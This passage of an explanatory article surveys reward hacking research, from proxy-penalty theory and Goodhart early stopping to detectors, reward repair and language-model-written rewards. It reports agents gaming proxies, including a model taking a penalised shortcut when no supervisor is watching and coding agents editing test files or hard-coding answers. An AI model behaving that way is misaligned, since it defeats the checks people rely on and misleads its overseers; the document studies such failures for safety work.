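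Chatbot developers already use a similar penalty, but it usually compares the probabilities of actions rather than the situations they lead to. In a simulation of insulin treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues found that giving slightly less insulin each time kept the actions close to the reference policy but moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The usual penalty also uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows much more slowly than χ². Applied to visits, it would be 4.6 for the robot on the back route, compared with 99 for χ².

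They tested the penalties in five simulations. In the traffic one, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was based on commuting time. The pandemic proxy left out political costs, and the insulin proxy put saving money ahead of the patient's health. For the chatbot, a small reward model served as the proxy for a larger one. The last was a grid game in which a robot waters tomatoes but can also earn proxy reward by standing where they all appear watered. These are median true returns over five runs, in thousands for traffic and insulin:

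| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

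In every case, optimising the proxy without a penalty did worse than the reference policy, even though the proxy and true rewards were correlated. Optimising it with the penalty on visits did better than the reference policy every time. In the pandemic simulation, this still fell far short of training on the true reward, perhaps because the penalty kept the agent too close to the reference policy to find a very different and better one.

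These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because for each kind of penalty the table uses the size that gave the best *true* return, which a designer couldn't measure. The formula for λ doesn't solve this, because it requires r. In the factory example, the ordinary robot injures someone about once every 160,000 hours, so estimating r, the correlation between distance and injury, would take many years of driving.

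*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) derives a tighter limit by training against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. In the factory example, this limit guarantees 1.6 fewer injuries for the cautious robot instead of 1.2, and allows 23.7 more for the robot on the back route, which is the number that occurs. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in all their test environments. But both limits rise above zero only when the proxy gain exceeds √((1 − r²) × χ²), so the new one guarantees a larger improvement without guaranteeing improvement in any additional cases.

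### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop working once people aim for it. In reinforcement learning, the true return often rises for a while as training improves the proxy, and then falls. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain this geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*.

Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. The possible policies fill a shape with flat walls, because visit counts can't be negative. Each reward is a direction in this space, and a policy's return depends on how far it lies in that direction. Training on the proxy moves the policy roughly in the direction that improves the proxy fastest.

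A person wants to get as far north as possible in a room, but follows a compass that points 60 degrees east of north. Each metre they walk takes them half a metre north, so the compass helps at first. Then they reach a wall that runs 120 degrees east of north. Each metre they walk along it still takes them half a metre in the compass's direction, but also half a metre south. The proxy (distance in the compass's direction) still improves, though more slowly than before, while the true return (distance north) falls.

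Karwowski and colleagues use this slowdown to decide when to stop. If the designer knows that the true reward is at most θ degrees from the proxy, training should stop when the next step would improve the proxy, per unit of distance, by less than sin θ times the fastest possible rate. In the room, sin 60° is 0.87 and walking along the wall improves the proxy at 0.5 times the fastest rate, so you would stop on reaching the wall. If the true direction were instead 60 degrees on the other side of the proxy direction, it would run exactly along the wall, and stopping there would forgo the steps that increase the true reward fastest.

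The experiments used small grids, trees and randomly generated environments, with random pairs of true and proxy rewards. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Early stopping prevented every fall, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The 19.3% isn't an estimate of how often real projects fail, since engineers don't choose rewards at random.

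The rule also depends on a good estimate of θ. Karwowski and colleagues warn that stopping early may give no protection if the true angle is larger than the estimate. The angle gives every place equal weight, so it can be very different from what ordinary driving suggests. In the factory example, the distance score and safety are 134 degrees apart, even though their correlation is 0.67 under the ordinary policy. Moving time directly from the busy aisle to the back route raises the score fastest, but it adds injuries from the first step.

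### Wrong weight, wrong concept, wrong scope

A designer who can't measure a correlation or an angle can still ask what kind of mistake the proxy might contain. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) distinguishes three kinds. A proxy has the wrong weights if it includes the right things but misjudges their relative importance. It has the wrong concept if it measures something else in place of what matters, and the wrong scope if it measures the right thing only in some places or at some times.

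They built nine flawed proxies in four simulations, trained agents on each, and checked whether the true reward fell as they made the agents' networks larger:

| Mistake | Example in a risk signal | Proxies for which the true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong weight | A crash penalty that 0.02 mm of progress cancels | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong concept | Distance in place of danger | 3 of 4 |
| Wrong scope | Counting only workers whom the cameras detect | 1 of 1 |

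Nine hand-picked cases are too few to show that a wrong concept is generally worse than a wrong weight. The count also depends on what the researchers varied. One wrong weight counted as harmless was in a video game, where the proxy undervalued smooth flying. Larger networks did no damage there, but longer training eventually did.

One of the four proxies with the wrong concept was a medical risk measure. The agent gave insulin to simulated patients with diabetes, and larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar more than smaller ones did. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward was the cost of treatment, and the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. A safety engineer would probably call the same result a success, so whether a proxy has failed depends on whose true reward it is judged by.

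In the best-known experiments, from 2022, Pan and colleagues trained policies to control a few cars joining a motorway among many simulated human drivers. The true goal was mainly short journeys, and the proxy was high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones learned to keep the cars stopped on the slip road. Average speed rose because most cars were already on the motorway and no longer had to slow for merging cars, but the average journey took much longer because the stopped cars never arrived.

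Four of the nine proxies had what Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*, a network size at which the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively and the true reward dropped sharply. Three of the four were in traffic tests: the average-speed proxy, one that measured speed only near the junction, and one that penalised lane changes too lightly. A proxy that penalised acceleration too lightly did no harm. In another traffic test, giving the agent finer control of the accelerator left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward.

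Pan and colleagues also found that, in most of the four settings they checked, the bad proxy had a strong positive correlation with the true reward over 30 test runs, even for agents that were exploiting the proxy. The correlation was negative only in the setting that replaced journey time with speed. Laidlaw and colleagues later found a positive correlation for that proxy too, over the states and actions of a policy based on human driving, so the sign can depend on whose driving the designer measures.

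### Do more capable agents exploit proxies more?

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to get worse as agents became more powerful. Newer evidence, mostly from language models, is mixed.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted a 2017 set of small grid games so that language models could play them as text. In some of the games, the agent earns an observed reward, while a hidden reward measures what the designer wants. Çağatan and Zhao trained four sizes of the same model, from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, all four did badly on both rewards, without the gap between the two that appeared later.

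In one game, a shortcut crosses a penalty tile. The observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always includes it. The smaller models learned to take the shortcut, and their hidden reward stayed near zero. At 7 billion parameters, two of three runs reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model still took the shortcut but did better at the real task, with an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap between the two rewards as narrower at the largest size, but by these rounded figures it is 15 points at both sizes.

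In another game, a boat should complete laps but earns reward for crossing arrow tiles. The models learned to step back and forth over a single tile, much as the simulated factory worker kept triggering the robot's emergency stop. At both 7 and 14 billion parameters, the observed reward settled at about 22 and the hidden reward at about 0, although completing laps would have earned about 50. Çağatan and Zhao think the models start out competent enough to find a rewarding trick at once, so they never try the better policy. Neither changing the training algorithm nor prompting the models to explore helped.

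A larger model did help in one game, where the observed and hidden rewards were identical. The agent had to cross an island without stepping into water, which ended the episode. Smaller models learned to head for the water, because drowning quickly lost less reward than wandering. One run of the largest model reached the goal almost every time, but other runs didn't.

Two other studies found opposite effects of model size. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models hacked less, and a better reward reduced hacking further, but a 32-billion-parameter model with the better reward and clean data still had a hacking rate of 11.9%. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that visible hacking in coding tasks appeared only above a certain model size, in models that could also predict what the automatic checker would accept.

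Comparisons between finished models are harder to interpret. *SpecBench* (2026) measured how much worse coding agents did on hidden tests than on visible ones. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests, and stronger models had smaller gaps, though no gap was zero. A strong model can often pass the tests by writing a correct program, so it has less need to game them.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from four leading companies on tasks with built-in shortcuts, such as a file containing the answers. The rate at which models exploited the tasks ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3 has the same underlying model as R1-Zero but a rate of only 0.6%, so size can't explain the difference. R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning and V3's mainly on examples, but other parts of that training also differed, so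 the comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause.

Thaman also found that models that produced almost no exploits on the standard tasks produced more on harder versions. This fits the explanation for the coding results that a capable model gains little by cheating when it can solve the task honestly. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from such comparisons, because the models also differ in their training, prompts and design.

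Much of the disagreement may come from what the researchers held fixed. Pan and colleagues trained every network on the flawed proxy itself, and in the motorway example the trick earned more proxy reward than honest merging, so a better optimiser will tend to find it. In the coding tests, a proper solution could earn full marks, so greater skill made it easier to score well honestly. A distance score is more like the motorway proxy. The dangerous back route scores higher than any safe route, so a larger network would give the robot no reason to avoid it.

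## Detecting and limiting the mismatch during training

A designer can rarely predict whether training will lead the robot to the blind corner, but can watch for signs that it has. The designer needs a second measure for this, as close to actual harm as possible, because a robot that exploits the risk signal scores better and better on it.

### Watching a training run

For the factory robot, the designer could proceed in this order:

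1. Choose an outcome measure, such as collisions with simulated workers, and keep it out of the reward.
2. Save a copy of the policy at regular intervals (a *checkpoint*), run each copy on test deliveries, and log the outcome measure beside the risk signal.
3. Run a reference policy, such as last year's cautious robot, on the same deliveries.
4. Watch recordings of deliveries where the risk signal and the outcome disagree.
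5. Write down, before training starts, which results will stop the run.

If the reward already includes a collision penalty, the first step needs a simulator or a set of factory layouts that training never uses. These invented results come from 100,000 simulated deliveries per policy:

| Policy | Average closeness penalty | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 20 | 12 |
| Checkpoint 1 | 15 | 10 |
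| Checkpoint 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 1 | 41 |

The penalty falls at every checkpoint, but collisions rise after the second. A rule that stops the run when collisions exceed twice the reference count would end it at checkpoint 4. A stricter rule, such as stopping at any rise, would end it at checkpoint 3 but would also end many healthy runs, since counts this small vary by chance. The team should choose the rule in advance because at checkpoint 3 the penalty is at its lowest so far, and it would be easy to dismiss the 16 collisions as chance. A rule based on collisions doesn't require an estimate of how far the proxy is from the true reward, which the early-stopping rule based on angles does.

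If the team goes back to checkpoint 2 because its five collisions were the lowest of four counts, that figure probably makes the checkpoint look safer than it is. New test deliveries would give a fairer figure. The same problem arises if the designer keeps adjusting the reward after seeing test results, because those results then influence training.

Collisions that occur while the risk signal is low show which dangers the formula misses. The designer should log both the number of these collisions per delivery and their share of all collisions, since the share can rise while the number falls. High readings without collisions may explain why the robot takes pointless detours.

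### How many harm-free deliveries are enough

Suppose a robot completes n independent deliveries without harming anyone. If the chance of harm on each delivery is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 harm-free deliveries. At five minutes each, that is 104 days of driving round the clock. For 1 in 100,000, it takes 300,000 deliveries, or nearly three years. A single collision along the way raises the first requirement from 30,000 deliveries to about 47,000.

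The count applies to one policy, so it starts again whenever training changes that policy. Testing many checkpoints also makes it likely that at least one will pass by luck. If 20 checkpoints all have a true rate of 1 in 10,000 and each makes 30,000 deliveries, the chance that at least one has a clean record is about 64%. Simulation makes the deliveries easier to run, but the bound then covers only simulated workers, and rerunning the same few layouts adds little independent evidence.

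If a robot has been trained to avoid close passes, counting them can't independently show whether it has become safer, because it will have few of them either way. Evaluators go back to such proxies because near misses are common enough to measure. If the robot passes too close to a worker on one delivery in 100, then 10,000 deliveries give about 100 near misses, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%, but probably no collisions.

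A better option is a second metric that rests on different assumptions, such as the earlier check with simulated workers who keep walking. But even a metric that training never uses can stop working. In preliminary experiments on language models, *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* found that training against one check for deception sometimes made a different check less reliable.

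### Automatic detectors

Nobody can watch every recording, so *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) presents six detectors that flag suspicious episodes. One tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward over 50 time steps and raises an alarm if the correlation falls more than 0.5 below the expected level, which is learned early in training. Another compares the ratio of the two rewards with its usual value. The other four look for unusual action sequences, odd patterns in the reward, implausible scores and tampering with the reward code.

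On 2,156 episodes labelled by three experts, the detectors together caught 81.7% of the hacked episodes, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. The share of correct alarms would be lower if hacking were rarer than in this sample, where it occurred in 21.3% of episodes. The figures imply false alarms in about 6% of honest episodes. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, if only one episode in 100 involved hacking, about seven alarms in eight would be false.

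Removing either of the two detectors that use the true reward lowered the overall F1 score from 80 to 76 out of 100, while removing any of the other four lowered it by at most 1.3 points. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined true objective, which many designers lack.

They report that hacking usually began between episodes 200 and 800. In about a quarter of cases, it appeared suddenly, over 10 to 20 episodes, so widely spaced checkpoints would detect it late. These timings are hard to reconcile with the size of the study, which averages only about 20 episodes per run (15,247 episodes across 15 environments, five algorithms and ten seeds).

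### Repairing the reward from comparisons

When designers find a problem in the log, most edit the reward by hand and train again. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, automated this process. Their method adds a correction to the designer's reward. In each round, the program trains a policy on the current reward, pairs its episodes with episodes from a reference policy, and asks a person which episode in each pair is better. A neural network then learns a correction that makes the reward agree with the person's answers.

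Suppose the distance score is higher for the back route, but a safety engineer prefers a delivery through the busy aisle. The correction could raise the reward for the aisle or lower it for the back route. The method is biased towards lowering it, because most known cases of reward hacking involve a reward that is too high for bad behaviour. It also keeps the correction small wherever the original reward matched the engineer's preferences. Both biases weaken over the rounds, in case the original reward was wrong in some other way.

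The researchers tested the method in the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato simulations, with three runs each. After two corrections, it beat every alternative in three of the four and matched the best alternative in traffic. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and penalising departures from the reference policy. The repaired policies also beat the reference policy in all four simulations. The method still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was randomly initialised, so the reference policy doesn't have to be good.

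Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved that once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free comparisons of every pair of episodes, based on how far each episode falls short of the best possible behaviour. In the experiments, a program supplied noisy comparisons based on the true reward. Real experts would struggle to make these comparisons, since an episode in the insulin simulation lasts 5,760 steps.

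Rare harm causes a more serious problem. If the back route leads to one collision in 50,000 deliveries, almost every recording of it shows a quick, uneventful trip. A person who judges by what happened would prefer these recordings to slow trips through the crowded aisle. The distance score also ranks them higher, so the method would not correct the score. The repair works only if the person can recognise the corner as dangerous without seeing an accident.

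### Training against the worst plausible reward

Instead of asking people for corrections, Liu and colleagues train against the worst true reward consistent with r, the proxy's correlation with the true reward under the reference policy. A policy's worst-case gain over the reference policy is

r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²),

with the gains and χ² measured as in the correlated-proxy formula. The difference is that this one subtracts the squared proxy gain from χ², because the proxy accounts for part of the move away from the reference policy.

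The guarantee depends heavily on r. For the cautious robot in the earlier example, r was 0.67 and the guarantee was 1.6 fewer injuries per million hours. Assuming an r of 0.9 would raise the guaranteed reduction to 2.7, and assuming 0.3 would lower it to almost zero. Liu and colleagues tried several values of r in each simulation and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. This method doesn't use the true reward, but the worst-case return is calculated from r, so the method can't show that r is right.

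A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as journey time, acceleration and the gap between vehicles, and searches only for the worst weights. The designer can use these weights to see which part of the reward is easiest to exploit. This version performed best when the true reward used the listed features and performed worse when it included others.

Like the correlated-proxy method, both versions use a second neural network to estimate χ². Liu and colleagues found that the earlier method had trained this network too little, so its policies still entered places that the reference policy never visited. More training made such visits much rarer. However, they excluded episodes with these visits from the worst-case returns and reported their frequency separately, so the worst-case returns don't measure the behaviour that most needs testing.

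### Discounting uncertain reward

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, makes an agent distrust high rewards that the evidence doesn't clearly support. The agent keeps several independent estimates of each action's value and also receives ratings from several annotators. It then chooses actions by

score = average value / [1 + λ(α × disagreement among estimates + β × disagreement among annotators)],

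where λ, α and β set the strength of the discount. Suppose a shortcut has an average value of 10 and the weighted disagreement adds 3 to the 1 in the denominator. Its score is 2.5, so the agent prefers a familiar route with a value of 6 and an added disagreement of 0.5, which scores 4.

The main test was a 10-by-10 grid with a goal worth 10 and three deceptive traps worth 4 each. In the last 100 episodes, an ordinary learner visited the traps about 4,290 times and the new agent 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%. Three existing methods that limit risky actions or policy changes did no better than the ordinary learner. In a separate comparison, both kinds of disagreement proved useful:

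| Method | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 16.2 |
| Both disagreements measured but not used to discount | 13.5 |
| Discount for disagreement among annotators | 9 |
| Discount for disagreement among estimates | 4 |
| Discount for both | about 0 |

The agent's average true return was still negative, at −4.0, compared with −19.8 for the ordinary learner. Singha also reports that the gap between observed and true return fell by 95.9%, to 3.2. But the published observed return is 9.1 and the true return is −4.0, a gap of 13.1, which would make the reduction about 83%.

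The test also made the traps easy to detect. The annotators were programs, and one of them gave random ratings at the traps, so they disagreed exactly where the reward was wrong. Real annotators might all overlook the blind corner, and the method would then have no disagreement to use.

The formula is also unsuitable for penalties. An action worth −10 with a disagreement of 3 scores −2.5, so the agent prefers it to an action that is certainly worth −5. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score assumes positive values. A designer who wants the agent to be cautious about harm should increase the estimated harm when it is uncertain, as some safety critics do, instead of dividing it. The convergence proof covers only a version that discounts the immediate reward, not the whole value used to choose actions.

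### Stress-testing the evaluator

Every remedy so far relies on some evaluator, whether it is a repaired reward, a group of annotators or an estimated correlation. A stress test looks for errors in that evaluator before a trained policy can exploit them. In the factory, the designer could take a recorded delivery and change one thing whose effect on danger is known, such as adding a worker behind the blind corner. If the replays then contain more collisions but the risk signal barely changes, the designer has found an error. The designer could also make a change that doesn't affect danger, such as repainting the floor, and check that the signal stays the same.

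Another test is to optimise the signal for longer than planned. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this with their repaired rewards, true returns stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations but eventually got worse in the insulin simulation. A repair that works for the planned training run may therefore fail in a longer one.

A designer can also score a finished policy under many plausible true rewards. Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of weights for each of several correlations. In the traffic and pandemic simulations, their policies' returns were higher on average and varied less than those of the earlier method over a wide range of correlations. But every sampled reward combined features they had listed, so if the list for the factory left out falling gearboxes, none of the 1,000 rewards would include them.

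The outcome measure needs testing as well. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents programming problems that they could cheat on by writing in the expected answers or editing the test files. They then checked several methods of detecting this cheating against human review. A language model judge worked very well in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little. Keeping a measure out of training therefore doesn't make it a good detector, and the designer should try it on known failures before relying on it.

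### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write reward functions, which shifts much of the designer's work from writing rewards to checking them. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write shaping rewards for 13 tasks, mostly small grid games with a reward only for success. Two kinds of mistake recurred. In some cases, the rewards for small steps were so large that finishing the task hardly mattered. One reward function gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. In other cases, the model misread the game's code, for instance by confusing the numbers that stand for different actions. More rarely, the shaping was too weak to help.

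To find such faults, the researchers trained an agent for 500 episodes and applied simple rules. An average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20% suggested that the agent was collecting reward without doing the task. If both were below 0.1, the shaping was probably too weak. The language model then received its own code, the results and the diagnosis, and rewrote the reward, up to three times. These are average success rates over ten runs:

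| Task | No shaping | First draft | After refinement | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key, open a door, reach a goal | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Find a key and get through a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Cross a gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

On the lava task, which is the closest to a safety problem, the agent performed worse with the first draft than with no shaping. Refinement recovered only part of the lost performance.

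Extra training didn't explain the gains in the two key tasks, but the diagnosis may not have been the main cause either. When the model was given only the success rate and average reward, its rewrites reached 68.6% on the door task and 11.5% on the corridor task. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes, without saying which one had occurred, raised these to 87.6% and 70.7%. In a stricter comparison, three language models received the full description of the game and the list of mistakes before writing their first drafts. Refinement then changed success by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The easiest improvement is probably to give the model the list at the start.

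The rules also raised false alarms. In a small test on the corridor task, switching off the rule for suspiciously high reward increased success from 71% to 100%. The simulated running and hopping robot tasks have no test for success, so the program always recorded a success rate of zero. It therefore reported reward hacking in every round, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward. The hopping robot ended with a return of 525, compared with 882 for one trained on the standard reward for the same total number of episodes.

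Wang and colleagues recommend diagnosis only where the measure of success suits the task. In the factory example, a success test based on deliveries would detect a robot that circles in the depot collecting reward, but not one that completes every delivery by way of the blind corner.

### Which remedy for which fault

The remedies require different kinds of knowledge about the true reward:

| Fault in the risk signal | Suitable remedy | What the designer needs |
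|---|---|---|
| Right quantities, wrong weights | Training against the worst weights | A list of everything that matters, and an estimate of r |
| Wrong quantity, such as distance in place of danger | Repair from comparisons | People who can tell which of two episodes is better |
| High reward where the evidence is thin or conflicting | Uncertainty discounting | Estimates or ratings that disagree where the reward is wrong |
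| Reward for small steps that outweighs the task | Diagnosis from success rates | A reliable test of success |
| Unknown fault | Evaluator stress tests | Cases whose danger is already known |

None of these remedies needs a formula for the full true reward, but most of them work only if someone notices or describes the harm. Worst-case training is a partial exception. If the reference policy rarely uses the back route, the method penalises moving there even if nobody has noticed the blind corner. However, it would discourage a new, safe route just as strongly, and it gives no such protection if last year's robot already used the back route every day.

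Liu and colleagues suggest combining the remedies by using the worst-case weights to decide what to ask people about, though they haven't tested this. In the factory, if the weights showed that the robot's score depended mainly on its distance from workers, the designer could ask the safety engineer to compare deliveries with similar distances but different speeds and sightlines. The designer could then use the engineer's answers to correct the reward before the next training run.
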